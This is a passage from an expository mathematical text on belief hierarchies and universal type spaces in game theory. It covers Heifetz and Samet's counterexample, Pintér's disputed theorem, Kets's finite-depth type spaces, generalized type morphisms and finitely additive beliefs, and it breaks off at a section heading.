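As in Heifetz's construction, we require coherence at every level. Let H be the set of all hierarchies that meet this requirement, and suppose Ann's is (t₁, t₂, t₃, …). By coherence, all her beliefs of high enough order give a cylinder set in S × H the same probability. For any two cylinder sets, one of her beliefs assigns a probability to both, so if the sets don't overlap, their probabilities add up to the probability of their union. Ann's hierarchy therefore defines a *finitely additive* measure on the cylinder sets.

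Countable additivity concerns infinitely many cylinder sets at once. If these involve higher and higher orders of Bob's beliefs, no single belief of Ann's covers them all, and coherence alone doesn't guarantee that their probabilities add up. The earlier constructions used compact sets to guarantee this. The measure has a countably additive extension to all the events in S × H exactly when it is countably additive on the cylinder sets, and that extension is unique.

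### Sets that shrink to nothing

The counterexample builds on an older one from probability theory. Kolmogorov had proved his extension theorem for real-valued coordinates, and other mathematicians had proved a version for arbitrary sets when the coordinates are independent. Erik Sparre Andersen and Jessen (1948), in *On the Introduction of Measures in Infinite Product Sets*, showed that the theorem does not hold for arbitrary sets in general. Joseph Doob and Sparre Andersen himself had each earlier produced an incomplete proof that it did.

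They divide a circle of length 1 into infinitely many pieces. One way is to choose a rotation by an irrational fraction of a full turn, and to put two points in the same family if repeating the rotation, forwards or backwards, takes one to the other. We then pick one point from each family. The chosen points form one piece, and rotating it repeatedly, forwards or backwards, gives the others. The pieces don't overlap, and together they cover the circle.

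We list the pieces and remove them one at a time. Let A₀ be the whole circle and Aₖ what remains after we remove the first k pieces. Cutting the circle open at a point turns these sets into subsets of [0, 1], the form Heifetz and Samet use. The sets shrink, and no point belongs to all of them, because each point lies in a piece that we eventually remove.

Even so, each Aₖ has *outer length* 1, meaning that every Borel set containing Aₖ has length 1. The Borel sets are the members of the smallest sigma-algebra that contains every interval. Suppose that a Borel set of length less than 1 contained Aₖ. The k removed pieces would then contain a set of positive length. The circle contains infinitely many non-overlapping rotated copies of those k pieces, and each copy would contain a set of the same positive length, so the total length of these sets would exceed the length of the circle.

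This property lets us choose a number uniformly from Aₖ. The events are the sets B ∩ Aₖ, where B is a Borel set, and the probability of B ∩ Aₖ is the length of B. If two Borel sets have the same intersection with Aₖ, they differ only outside Aₖ, so their difference has length zero and both give the same probability.

Consider sequences x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each xₖ belongs to Aₖ. For every n, we define a probability measure νₙ on the first n numbers by choosing x uniformly from Aₙ₋₁ and setting all n equal to x. This is possible because Aₙ₋₁ lies inside all the earlier sets. The probability that xₖ is in Bₖ for every k < n is the length of the intersection of B₀, …, Bₙ₋₁. Without a condition on the last number, this is the probability that νₙ₋₁ gives to the remaining conditions, so the measures are coherent.

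They have no common countably additive extension to infinite sequences. Such an extension would give probability 1 to the first n numbers being equal, for every n, so it would give probability 1 to all the numbers being equal. But their common value would then have to belong to every Aₖ, and no number does. The extension would therefore give probability 1 to the empty set.

Kolmogorov's proof fails here because it needs to replace events with slightly smaller compact sets. The one piece missing from A₁ has positive outer length, because countably many rotated copies of it cover the circle. Compact subsets of A₁ therefore can't have lengths arbitrarily close to 1, so the uniform measure on A₁ isn't regular.

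### From numbers to beliefs

Sparre Andersen and Jessen could choose a different set for each coordinate. In a belief hierarchy, only S is open to choice, because S determines the space of first-order beliefs, which determines the space of second-order beliefs, and so on. Heifetz and Samet therefore first rebuild the example so that every coordinate comes from the same set. They take

S = A₀ × A₁ × A₂ × …,

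so that a state of nature is itself an infinite sequence of numbers, one from each Aₖ. They then define a measure μₙ on lists of n states, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁. In these lists, each state repeats the one before it, moved one place to the right, with a new number in front.

| | In A₀ | In A₁ | In A₂ | In A₃ | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | u | v | w | x | … |
| s₁ | y | u | v | w | … |
| s₂ | z | y | u | v | … |

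Different letters stand for independently chosen numbers, each uniform on the smallest set it must belong to. In a list of three states, u must belong to A₀, A₁ and A₂, so we choose it from A₂. In a list of n states, we choose it from Aₙ₋₁. The measure μₙ therefore exists for every n, and ignoring the last state turns it into μₙ₋₁. But in an infinite list, u would have to belong to every Aₖ, which is impossible, so no measure on infinite lists has all the μₙ as its marginals.

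It remains to turn states into beliefs. Heifetz and Samet read a list s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃, … as the following description:

- the true state of nature is s₀
- Bob is certain of s₁
- Bob is certain that Ann is certain of s₂
- Bob is certain that Ann is certain that Bob is certain of s₃

and so on. The states in the list may all differ, because a player can be certain of something false. The states s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ determine Bob's first n − 1 orders of belief, so the measure μₙ becomes a measure over the state of nature and those beliefs, which is what Ann needs for her belief of order n. We call the resulting hierarchy κ. At the first order, Ann considers the numbers in the true state independent and uniform. At the second, she is also certain that Bob is certain of a wrong state, namely the true one shifted by one place with a new number in front.

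This translation mustn't lose or merge any events. The state s₁ appears in Bob's beliefs at every order, s₂ at every order from the second, and so on, so a description of his beliefs repeats these states many times. The descriptions in which the repeated states agree form an event, because S has countably many events that together distinguish any two states. Each event about lists of states therefore corresponds to exactly one event about beliefs of this kind, and the coherence of the measures μₙ carries over to κ.

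For each n, let Dₙ be the event that the following n numbers are equal: the first number in the true state, the second number in the state Bob is certain of, the third number in the state Bob is certain that Ann is certain of, and so on. Ann gives every Dₙ probability 1. But the events Dₙ can't all hold at once, since the common number would then belong to every Aₖ. A type with the hierarchy κ would have a countably additive measure, which would give probability 1 to the intersection of the Dₙ. So no type in any type space has this hierarchy.

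The problem does not appear at any finite order. Consider a type space in which each type is an infinite list of states (s₁, s₂, s₃, …), and a player of this type is certain that the state of nature is s₁ and that the other player's type is (s₂, s₃, …). For any n, we can add a type for Ann with a belief about the state of nature s₀ and Bob's type (s₁, s₂, …). Under this belief, s₀, …, sₙ₋₁ are distributed according to μₙ, and every later state equals some fixed state. Her first n orders of belief are exactly those of κ, so every finite part of κ occurs at some type. With the full hierarchy κ, however, Ann has no belief about Bob's complete hierarchy, the further layer that Tan and Werlang showed to be redundant when it exists.

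The set S in this example has a natural notion of distance, since it is a subset of an infinite product of intervals. But it isn't Polish, so Brandenburger and Dekel's theorem doesn't cover it. Heifetz's theorem covers S, but only for regular beliefs, and Ann's first-order belief in κ is already irregular.

### Collecting the hierarchies that do occur

If some coherent hierarchies aren't types, there might be no largest type space. To make this precise, we compare type spaces using morphisms. A *type morphism* sends each type in one type space to a type of the same player in another, and preserves beliefs. If it sends t to t′, then t′ gives each event E the probability that t gives to the set of combinations that the morphism sends into E. A type space on S is *universal* if every type space on S has exactly one morphism into it. At most one space is universal, apart from the names of its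 types. If there were two, going from either one to the other and back would be a morphism from that space to itself. The only such morphism leaves every type where it is, so the two spaces match type by type.

In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, Heifetz and Samet proved that every measurable space S has a universal type space. Earlier authors had defined the universal space by a rule that hierarchies must satisfy. Heifetz and Samet instead built it from the set U of all hierarchies we get by unfolding a type in some type space on S. There are too many type spaces to form a set, but every hierarchy is a point in one fixed product space, so U is a set.

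Each hierarchy in U must have a countably additive measure over S × U, which we can construct from any type with that hierarchy. The type has a countably additive measure over S and the other player's types in its own type space, and replacing each of those types with its hierarchy turns this into a measure over S × U. Every type with the same hierarchy gives the same measure, even if the types come from different type spaces, because a hierarchy corresponds to at most one measure. The hierarchy κ isn't in U because no type has it, so we can't construct a measure for κ this way.

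The map from hierarchies to measures must also be measurable, meaning that for every event E and every p, the hierarchies whose measure assigns E probability at least p must form an event. This is immediate if E is a condition on the first k orders, since the belief of order k + 1 determines the probability of E. For all other events, Heifetz and Samet use a lemma about a *field* of sets. A field is a collection that contains the whole space and is closed under complements and finite unions, and the cylinder sets form one. The lemma states that if a field generates the events of X, then the sets {μ : μ(E) ≥ p}, with E in the field, generate all the events of Δ(X).

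To prove the lemma, call an event E *good* if the restricted sets generate {μ : μ(E) ≥ p} for every p. Every member of the field is good, and limits preserve this property:

- If E₁ ⊇ E₂ ⊇ … are good, so is their intersection, because its probability is at least p exactly when every Eₙ has probability at least p.
- If E₁ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ … are good, so is their union, because its probability is at least p exactly when, for every m, some Eₙ has probability at least p − 1/m.

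By the monotone class theorem, a collection that contains a field and is closed under both kinds of limit contains every event the field generates, so every event is good.

Every type space has exactly one morphism into U, which sends each type to its own hierarchy. This is because morphisms preserve hierarchies, and the hierarchy of each member of U is that member itself. The lemma uses only the behaviour of probabilities along growing and shrinking sequences of events, so the theorem also covers some non-additive beliefs, such as those in David Schmeidler's decision theory. It doesn't cover knowledge, for which no universal space exists.

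Heifetz and Samet also build the universal space from statements instead of measures. An *expression* is an event in S, the complement of an expression, the intersection of two expressions, or a statement of the form "player i gives e probability at least p", where e is an expression. In the first section's example, "Bob gives probability at least 0.5 to demand being low and Ann being certain that it is high" is an expression that holds when Bob is of type b. A type's description consists of all the expressions about its player's beliefs that hold for it. The type's probability for e is the largest p for which the description contains "i gives e probability at least p". The universal space consists of all the descriptions that occur in some type space. The sets that expressions define form a field, so the same lemma applies. There is only one universal space, so this construction gives the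 same space as before.

With expressions, coherence becomes a kind of logical consistency. For instance, a coherent description can't contain both an expression and its complement. And if it contains "Ann gives e at least p" for every p below 0.7, it must also contain "Ann gives e at least 0.7". This rule has infinitely many premises, so one can't state it in a logic whose formulas and proofs are finite. In such a logic, a description is consistent whenever all its finite parts are, so the description of κ is consistent even though it belongs to no type. Martin Meier therefore used a logic with infinitely long formulas. Guarino (2017), in *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems*, extended Meier's logic to players with conditional beliefs and proved that every consistent set of formulas in the extended logic holds at some state of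 some type space. This gives an explicit construction of the universal space for conditional beliefs, whose existence Battigalli and Siniscalchi had conjectured.

Meier also proved that U is complete, meaning that every countably additive measure over S × U belongs to some type in U. We can see this by adding a new type of Ann's to U with any such measure. The enlarged space is a type space, so it has a morphism into U. This morphism leaves Bob's types unchanged, so it sends the new type to a type in U with the same measure. Guarino points out that completeness also follows from Lambek's lemma, a general result of category theory about objects called final coalgebras. According to *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010), Larry Moss and Ignacio Viglizzo used final coalgebras to clarify and generalize Heifetz and Samet's construction. So Mertens and Zamir's equation for types, T = Δ(S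 × T) with two players, still holds for U. Without a topology, it may fail for the set of all coherent hierarchies.

### Cutting the universal space out of the coherent hierarchies

The definition of U refers to every type space, so it is of little help in checking whether a given hierarchy is a type. In the 1999 paper, Heifetz and Samet show how to obtain U from H by removing hierarchies in rounds.

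The first round keeps the hierarchies whose finitely additive measure on cylinder sets extends to a countably additive measure on S × H. These hierarchies form the set G₀, which excludes κ but still contains other hierarchies that can't be types. For example, if Bob is certain of some state of nature and certain that Ann has the hierarchy κ, his measure puts all its weight on one point, so it is countably additive and his hierarchy is in G₀. But his hierarchy can't be a type, because no type space contains a type of Ann's with the hierarchy κ.

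The next round therefore keeps only the hierarchies in G₀ whose measure is concentrated on S × G₀. These form the set G₁, which excludes Bob's hierarchy. The following round removes Ann's hierarchy if she is certain that Bob has the one just excluded, and later rounds do the same for higher orders of belief, much as in Brandenburger and Dekel's construction.

Brandenburger and Dekel needed only one infinite sequence of rounds, because their sets are events and, by countable additivity, the intersection has probability 1 if each set does. But G₀ may not be an event, and then it has no probability. Heifetz and Samet call a measure *concentrated* on a set if every event that contains the set has probability 1. Such a measure defines a measure on the set itself, just as we used length to define a uniform measure on each Aₖ.

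Under this definition, the argument about intersections fails. Length is concentrated on each of the sets A₀, A₁, A₂, …, although their intersection is empty. Similarly, a hierarchy might survive every finite round because its measure is concentrated on each of the sets G₀, G₁, G₂, …, but not on the set of hierarchies that survive all the finite rounds. We would then have to remove it in a further round, which could make another removal necessary, and so on.

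Heifetz and Samet therefore number the rounds with *ordinals*, which continue 0, 1, 2, … with an infinite number ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A hierarchy survives round α if it has survived all earlier rounds and its measure is concentrated on the combinations in which the other player's hierarchy has survived them too. Every round before the procedure ends removes at least one hierarchy, so the cardinality of the set of rounds can't exceed that of H. They give no other bound, and they neither prove that countably many rounds are always enough nor give an example that needs more.

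The set that remains at the end is U. No member of U drops out, because its measure is concentrated on combinations in which the other player's hierarchy is also in U. Conversely, when the procedure ends, every remaining hierarchy has a countably additive measure concentrated on the remaining hierarchies. The remaining hierarchies therefore form a type space, and the lemma about fields again shows that the map from types to measures is measurable. Unfolding a type in this space gives back the same hierarchy, so each remaining hierarchy occurs at some type and belongs to U.

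The result can also be stated without rounds. For any subset X of G₀, let F(X) be the set of hierarchies in X whose measure is concentrated on S × X. (With more than two players, each player has a separate set.) A *fixed point* is a set with F(X) = X, which makes it similar to a belief-closed set, though it need not be closed or even an event. Heifetz and Samet prove that U is a fixed point and contains all the others, so to show that a hierarchy is a type, it is enough to find one fixed point that contains it.

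When every coherent hierarchy has a countably additive extension, as it does if S is Polish, G₀ equals H. Every measure is then concentrated on S × G₀, so the procedure ends immediately and U equals H.

### Pintér's contrary theorem

In *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, Pintér (2012) states a theorem that, on any measurable space S, the universal type space contains every hierarchy of beliefs. This seems to contradict Heifetz and Samet's counterexample, but Pintér maintains that the two are compatible because the hierarchy in the counterexample doesn't meet his definition of a hierarchy.

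With two players, Pintér's definition starts with Θ₀ = Δ(S) and continues with Θ₁ = Δ(S × Θ₀), Θ₂ = Δ(S × Θ₁) and so on. A hierarchy is a sequence with one measure from each set, each the appropriate marginal of the next. Heifetz and Samet define a belief of order k as a measure over the state of nature and a list of the other player's lower-order beliefs. But coherence means that the last belief in the list determines the earlier ones, so Pintér's definition omits only redundant information. Both definitions use the same events, generated by statements of the form "gives E probability at least p". Pintér's hierarchies are therefore the members of H, including κ, and the two results do conflict.

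Pintér reaches the opposite conclusion from a simplified version of the example, in which a state of nature is a single number in A₀ = [0, 1] and Bob's possible first-order beliefs include certainty of any number in A₁. He shows that the pairs of equal numbers, one from A₀ and one from A₁, don't form an event in S × Δ(S), and infers that the measure on those pairs isn't a second-order belief. But [0, 1] is Polish, so every coherent hierarchy on it is a type, and the simplified version couldn't have been a counterexample. Heifetz and Samet made each state an infinite sequence so that s₀ and s₁ both come from the same S. The condition that the first number in s₀ equals the second number in s₁ is then an event in S × S.

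Heifetz and Samet rearrange the factors of the product S × S × … × S when they define μₙ. This is harmless, because the events of a product come from conditions on single coordinates, and listing the coordinates in another order changes neither the events nor their probabilities. Pintér also objects to the rearrangement, calling it a "crucial flaw" because a product of sets depends on the order of its factors. We can avoid the issue by defining μₙ directly from the pattern of repeated numbers in the table above.

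Since κ is a hierarchy by Pintér's definition, his proof must contain an error. The proof relies on a condition he calls ε-completeness. Roughly, this condition requires every set, even one that isn't an event, to keep the same *outer probability* when we move to a higher order of belief. A set's outer probability is the smallest probability of any event containing it. Pintér explains the idea by saying that players learn nothing new about the world when they think through their own hierarchies.

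In κ, Ann does learn something in this sense. The states of nature whose first number lies outside A₁ don't form an event, but under her first-order belief they have a positive outer probability, equal to the outer length of the piece missing from A₁. At the second order, she is certain that the first number in the true state equals the second number in the state Bob is certain of. That second number always lies in A₁, so the outer probability of those states falls to zero.

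Pintér argues in an appendix that every coherent hierarchy is ε-complete, but checks the condition only for finite unions of rectangles. Sparre Andersen and Jessen's measures also satisfy this weaker condition, although they have no extension. They satisfy it because, if a finite union of rectangles in the larger product lies above a given set, its projection is a finite union of rectangles inside that set with at least the same probability. Ann's certainty that two numbers are equal concerns a diagonal, which is an event but not a finite union of rectangles, so the weaker condition does not cover it.

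The repository of Corvinus University of Budapest lists Pintér's paper as an unpublished working paper. Five years later, Guarino accepted the 1999 counterexample and concluded that, without topological assumptions, one can't identify the set of all types with the set of all coherent hierarchies.

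## Changing which subsets count as events

In Heifetz and Samet's counterexample, some coherent hierarchies fail to be types because of how the modeller chose S. The choice of events on the players' sets of types also matters, as we can see by keeping S and the types fixed and changing only the sigma-algebra. If we remove events, a type may no longer have beliefs above some order. If we add them, there may no longer be a belief-preserving map between two type spaces, or a universal type space.

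### Types that cannot tell other types apart

Each of Harsanyi's types determines beliefs of every order, but a real person may think about what a rival believes and go no further. In *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Kets (2012) models such people with *extended type spaces*, in which different types of the same player may have beliefs defined on different sigma-algebras.

The following example takes its types from *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2021), a rewritten version of the paper. The uncertain fact is whether demand is high or low. Ann and Bob have the same four types. If Ann is of type HL, for instance, she is certain that demand is high and that Bob is certain it is low.

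| Type | Measure if every set of types is an event | Measure with fewer events |
|---|---|---|
| HH | (1, HL) with 1 | (1, {HH, HL}) with 1 |
| HL | (1, LL) with 1 | (1, {LL, LH}) with 1 |
| LL | (0, LH) with 1 | (0, {LL, LH}) with 1 |
| LH | (0, HH) with 1 | (0, {HH, HL}) with 1 |

If every set of types is an event, each type determines a full belief hierarchy, as usual. Ann of type HH is certain that Bob is of type HL, so she is certain that he is certain that she is certain of low demand, and so on at every order.

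Now suppose the only events on the other player's types are {HH, HL}, {LL, LH}, the empty set and the whole set. Ann of type HH gives {HH, HL} probability 1. Both types in this set are certain of high demand, so she still has a second-order belief. But Bob of type HH is certain that she is certain of high demand, while Bob of type HL is certain that she is certain of low demand. To have a belief about which of these is true, Ann needs a probability for {HH}, which is no longer an event. She has no probability for it, not even zero, and therefore no third-order belief. In Kets's terms, her *depth of reasoning* is 2.

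This isn't an ordinary type space, because the map from types to measures isn't measurable. Bob is certain that Ann's type lies in {HH, HL} if his own type is HH or LH, but {HH, LH} isn't an event. Kets replaces measurability with a weaker condition that defines the events in stages. At first, no two types can be told apart. Beliefs about demand alone then separate {HH, HL} from {LL, LH}, and beliefs about demand and these two sets separate all four types. The condition allows a sigma-algebra if it is the one generated by the beliefs on another allowed sigma-algebra. It also allows ordinary measurable type spaces, whose types have infinite depth.

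The word "exactly" rules out a case in which depth would make no sense. Suppose {LL} and {LH} were separate events but {HH} and {HL} were not. Ann could then reason about Bob's second-order beliefs if he was certain of low demand, but not if he was certain of high demand. When the condition holds, every type has a definite depth, but types of the same player can have different depths. For example, if Bob's type HH had every set of Ann's types available while his other types kept the coarser events, only HH would have a third-order belief.

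Conversely, Kets proves in the later version that every hierarchy of finite or infinite depth belongs to some type. For finite depth this is easy, because the player's last belief serves as the type's measure. For infinite depth she needs an extension theorem, and she excludes Heifetz and Samet's counterexample by assuming that the sets of hierarchies have the same events as Souslin spaces.

### Certainty from a public announcement

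Two people who look each other in the eye can easily be certain that they have eye contact, that the other is certain of it, and so on. Kets shows that players of depth 2 can have these beliefs too, because all these statements correspond to the same set.

To adapt one of her examples, suppose that a regulator may keep the market closed, so that S has a third member. The types HH, HL, LL and LH have heard a public announcement that the market will open. We add three types that have heard nothing:

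- OO gives high and low demand probability ½ each, and is certain that the other player's type is OO or OC
- OC has the same belief about demand, and is certain that the other player's type is C
- C is certain that the market will stay closed and that the other player's type is C

The smallest events on types are {HH, HL}, {LL, LH}, {OO, OC} and {C}. Let A be the event that both players have heard the announcement. Each of the first four types is certain that the other player's type is among the same four, and no other type is. So both players are certain of A in exactly the states in A, and applying the certainty operator repeatedly always gives A. A statement of any order about the announcement is therefore equivalent to one that Ann can assess. In general, Kets proves that a player of finite depth can have a belief about a higher-order event only if that event coincides with one of low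 enough order.

By contrast, mutual certainty of the statement "the market will open", taken by itself, fails at the third order. Every type except C is certain that the market will open. The types that are also certain that the other player is certain of it are HH, HL, LL, LH and OO. This set isn't an event, because it contains OO without OC, so no type can have a belief about it.

The fact that the market will open is nevertheless commonly certain throughout A by the criterion that uses evident events, because A is 1-evident and both players are certain of the fact there. In an ordinary type space, monotonicity would then imply certainty at every order, but here monotonicity applies only when the larger set is an event. Kets concludes that common certainty is easier to reach than its order-by-order definition suggests.

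If Ann had a probability for the larger set, it would have to be 1, because the set contains all the types that have heard the announcement. The two definitions give different results only because Kets treats a missing event as having no probability even when only one value is possible. Her reason is that a player who has heard no announcement finds the different possibilities too hard to think through, whereas an announcement makes the other player's higher-order beliefs transparent.

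### Why no space contains them all

Suppose the modeller adds to the four types in the table a type of Bob's who is certain of high demand but thinks Ann equally likely to be certain of high or of low demand. In an ordinary type space, Ann's existing types could give the new type probability zero and keep all their beliefs. This is impossible with the coarser events, because the new type has the same first-order belief as HH and HL, and Ann can assign a probability only to the set containing all three. Ann of type HH is still certain of this set, but it now contains a type outside the original space. The original types no longer form a belief-closed part of the larger space, since that would require Ann to give probability 1 to an event made up only of original types.

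A universal space would have to include both the original types, as a belief-closed part, and the new type. Kets uses this conflict to prove that no universal space exists for the class of all her type spaces, provided each player has at least two basic possibilities to be uncertain about. The proof uses types of depth 2, but she notes that any other finite depth would also work. She also constructs a canonical space that contains hierarchies of every depth, but it doesn't contain every type space as a belief-closed part.

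Kets describes Ann as ruling out, in the small space, that Bob is unsure what she believes, though it might be more accurate to say that the modeller rules it out, since Ann has no beliefs about the matter. Ruling it out still affects predictions. When Kets computes rationalizable actions, Ann's conjecture about Bob's action can't differ between types that she can't tell apart, so it can include only actions that are rationalizable for all of them. Adding a type to a set of such types can therefore eliminate a conjecture, and with it one of Ann's own actions. Kets gives an example in which a type and its counterpart in a larger space have different rationalizable actions, and concludes that anyone who wants predictions for every situation must consider all the type spaces.

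### A small doubt about infinite depth

A universal space can exist even when players have finite depth. Heifetz and Kets construct one in which a player at each order either stops reasoning or continues. A player who stops at order k has beliefs only about opponents who stopped earlier, while a player who continues can also imagine opponents who continue. Each player distinguishes all the hierarchies he or she can imagine. However, a player of finite depth must think that everyone else reasons less deeply, which Kets's extended type spaces don't require. Mertens and Zamir's space is the part of this universal space where everyone has infinite depth and there is common certainty of this.

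Heifetz and Kets use it to test Weinstein and Yildiz's result that types with a single rationalizable action lie arbitrarily close to every type. Suppose that attacking pays s if the other player attacks too and s − 1 if not, while holding back pays 0. Attacking is always best if s is 2, and holding back is always best if s is −1. Suppose a player of depth 1 thinks these two values equally likely. Such a player has no beliefs about the other player's beliefs, and Heifetz and Kets assume that the player therefore can't rule out any action of the opponent. The average of s is ½, so attacking is best if the other player attacks, and holding back is best if the other player holds back. Both actions are therefore rationalizable, and they remain so if the player's probabilities change slightly, because the average of s stays between 0 and 1.

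A player of depth 2 who thinks the two values equally likely, and believes that the opponent is of the kind just described, can't rule out either of the opponent's actions, so both of the player's own actions are rationalizable again. Like Weinstein and Yildiz, Heifetz and Kets extend this reasoning to types of infinite depth, but they start from a type with two possible actions, whereas Weinstein and Yildiz start from a type with one action that is best whatever the other player does. In Heifetz and Kets's space, hierarchies of different depths are never close, so small changes in belief can't turn a player who has stopped reasoning into one who continues.

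They prove that in almost all games of a broad class, some types with infinite depth and almost common belief in everyone's infinite depth have several rationalizable actions, as do all types close enough to them. By contrast, when there is common certainty of infinite depth, several actions survive in this example only if the players commonly believe that each player's probability for s = 2 is close enough to ½. They prove a similar result for a standard model in which each player observes s with a little noise. If the noise is small enough, several actions can survive even after a signal that almost makes one of them best whatever the opponent does.

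The result depends on what players of depth 1 expect. Heifetz and Kets mention that experimental work commonly assumes such a player expects the opponent to choose at random. Attacking would then pay ½ × s + ½ × (s − 1) = s − ½ on average, which is zero when the average of s is exactly ½. The slightest change in beliefs would leave only one best action, and the argument could not begin.

### When a belief-preserving map does not exist

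Even in an ordinary type space, the sigma-algebra may contain events that have nothing to do with higher-order beliefs. These events matter when we compare two type spaces using morphisms. A morphism from one space to another must preserve beliefs and be measurable, which means that the types it sends into each event in the second space must form an event in the first. Every morphism preserves hierarchies, so if there is one from the first space to the second, the second contains all the hierarchies of the first. Friedenberg and Meier showed that the converse fails, as reported in *When Do Types Induce the Same Belief Hierarchy?* (Perea and Kets, 2016).

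For example, Ann has one type and Bob has two, b and b′, and every type gives high demand probability 0.7. In the coarse version of this space, the only nonempty event on Bob's types is {b, b′}. In the fine version, every subset is an event, and Ann gives b and b′ probability ½ each, independently of demand. The hierarchies are the same in both versions because b and b′ are redundant types.

The identity map is a morphism from the fine version to the coarse one, but there is no morphism in the other direction. A map that sends b and b′ to different types isn't measurable, because {b} is an event in the fine version but not in the coarse one. A map that sends both to b, or both to b′, is measurable but doesn't preserve Ann's beliefs, because she would have to give that type probability 1, and in the fine version she gives it ½.

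Perea and Kets therefore require a map to respect only the events that higher-order beliefs generate. These events form the sigma-algebra that Mertens and Zamir used to define non-redundant spaces, and Perea and Kets construct it in rounds:

- Begin with no distinctions between a player's types.
- In each round, form the sets of types that give E probability at least p, for every event E about the state of nature and the other players' types that uses only the distinctions made so far.
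- Take the smallest sigma-algebra that contains the sets from all the rounds.

After n rounds, two types are separated exactly when their beliefs differ at some order up to n. With finitely many types, each round divides the types into groups, and the procedure stops when a round splits none of them. If every set of types is an event, the first round separates HH and HL from LL and LH, and the second separates all four types. In the example with b and b′, no round separates the two types.

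A *generalized type morphism* must be measurable and preserve beliefs only for the events this procedure produces. Perea and Kets prove that one exists from a first type space to a second exactly when the second contains all the hierarchies of the first. Every map between the coarse and fine versions above qualifies, because {b} and {b′} aren't among the events produced. One can compare types from two different spaces by combining the spaces and running the procedure on the result. If a countable collection of sets generates the events of S, two types have the same hierarchy exactly when they lie in the same smallest event the procedure produces, so one can compare them without writing out an infinite hierarchy.

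### Finitely additive beliefs

With countably additive probabilities, the modeller often has to exclude some subsets from the events. Finitely additive probabilities avoid this problem, because any such measure on a field of sets extends to every subset of the space. They also have support in decision theory, where Savage's axioms for rational choice imply finite but not countable additivity. With finitely additive probabilities, the modeller can choose whether the events form a field, a sigma-algebra or the collection of all subsets. Martin Meier's *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* shows that the existence of a universal type space depends on this choice.

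Meier treats the possibilities together by fixing an infinite cardinal κ, the size of some infinite set. A *κ-field* is a field that also contains the intersection of any collection of fewer than κ of its members. If κ is the size of the set of whole numbers, a κ-field is a field, and if κ is the next larger cardinal, it is a sigma-algebra. He assumes that κ is *regular*, meaning that a set of size κ is never the union of fewer than κ sets that are each smaller than κ. This assumption excludes no cases, because if κ is not regular, every κ-field also satisfies the intersection condition for the next larger cardinal, which is regular.

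A universal type space exists for each regular κ. Meier builds it from descriptions, as Heifetz and Samet did, but lets an expression join any collection of fewer than κ others. Because the bound κ limits the length of expressions, all the expressions form a set, and so do all the descriptions.

The longer expressions are necessary because we can no longer determine probabilities by taking limits. Heifetz and Samet's lemma about fields, which let them use finite expressions, fails for finitely additive beliefs. Heifetz also found hierarchies whose finite orders are consistent with one another but which extend to the first infinite order in at least two ways. In Meier's space, every event is the set of descriptions that contain some expression e. The descriptions that include "this player gives e probability at least p" therefore also form an event, so the map from states to beliefs is measurable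 without any argument about limits. As before, the only morphism from another space sends each state to its description.

If every subset must be an event, no universal space exists when there are at least two players and two states of nature. Meier proves this by adapting an example that Heifetz and Samet used for knowledge. In the example, a state of the world consists of the result of a coin toss and each player's record, a sequence of zeros and ones with an entry for every ordinal below κ. Ann's entry 0 is 1 if she is certain of the coin's result and 0 if she gives heads and tails probability ½ each. Her entry 1 shows in the same way whether she is certain of Bob's entry 0, her entry 2 whether she is certain of his entry 1, and so on.

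The first infinite position, ω, has no entry just before it. Meier therefore requires that the entries before ω, and before every later position with no immediate predecessor, are all zeros from some point onwards. Ann's entry at ω then shows whether she is certain that this run of zeros in Bob's record begins at an even or an odd position. The requirement also limits each record to finitely many ones, so there are exactly κ states.

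Meier constructs the players' beliefs one position at a time. A theorem of Łoś and Marczewski lets him extend a finitely additive measure to a new set, giving that set any probability between its inner and outer measures. If Ann's entry is 0, these bounds are 0 and 1, so he can choose ½. At the end he extends each measure to all subsets.

If two states first differ at position α, no expression with at most α levels of belief distinguishes them, but some expression with α + 1 levels does. All κ states therefore have different descriptions. Suppose a universal space U existed, and choose a regular κ larger than the number of states in U. A morphism from Meier's space into U would preserve descriptions, so it would have to send the κ states to κ different states of U. This is impossible because U has fewer than κ states. The proof doesn't require the morphism to be unique, so it also rules out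 a space into which every other space has at least one morphism.

When κ is fixed, larger type spaces cause no such conflict, because states that differ only in longer expressions have the same description and the morphism merges them. But the merged states can still differ in what the players believe. For any κ, some type spaces have two states with the same description up to κ and different descriptions for some larger cardinal.

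## Beliefs represented as sets of possibilities

A player can have beliefs without assigning probabilities. In Aumann's partition model, and in much of logic and computer science, Ann's belief is the nonempty set of states she considers possible, and she believes an event if the event contains every state in that set. Most of the earlier construction carries over, and the possible beliefs at each finite order become simple enough to count. But a universal space no longer exists unless the modeller restricts which sets can be beliefs or how deeply the players reason.

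### Counting the hierarchies

Ann has three possible first-order beliefs about demand: {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. She holds {0, 1} whenever she is unsure, whether she thinks high demand is very likely or very unlikely, because the model does not represent degrees of doubt.

Her second-order belief is a nonempty set of pairs, each consisting of a level of demand and one of Bob's three first-order beliefs. There are 2 × 3 = 6 such pairs, so she has 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible second-order beliefs.

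Projection now replaces the marginal. The projection of a second-order belief onto S is the set of demand levels that appear in its pairs, and coherence requires this set to be Ann's first-order belief. Her second-order belief therefore determines her first-order one, so there are 63 coherent hierarchies up to the second order. Seven of the second-order beliefs project to {1}, because the three pairs with high demand have seven nonempty subsets. Another seven project to {0}, and the remaining 7 × 7 = 49 project to {0, 1}.

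As with marginals, the projections don't determine the joint belief. The sets {(1, {1}), (0, {0})} and {(1, {0}), (0, {1})} have the same projections. But if Ann's belief is the first set, she thinks that Bob knows the level of demand, and if it is the second, she thinks that he is certain of the wrong level.

We pair each of the two levels of demand with each of Bob's 63 coherent hierarchies, which gives 126 pairs and 2¹²⁶ − 1 third-order beliefs, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷. Common certainty of coherence holds automatically because we use only Bob's coherent hierarchies.

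Every belief extends to the next order. To prove this here, we replace each pair with all the pairs that project to it, so we don't need Mertens and Zamir's lemma. For example, suppose Ann's second-order belief is {(1, {1})}, so she is certain that demand is high and that Bob is certain of it. Seven of Bob's hierarchies up to the second order project to {1}. In the extension we constructed, Ann considers all seven possible, so she has no opinion about what Bob thinks she believes. Any other nonempty subset of the seven also gives an extension, so her belief has 127 extensions.

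### Why some beliefs must be missing

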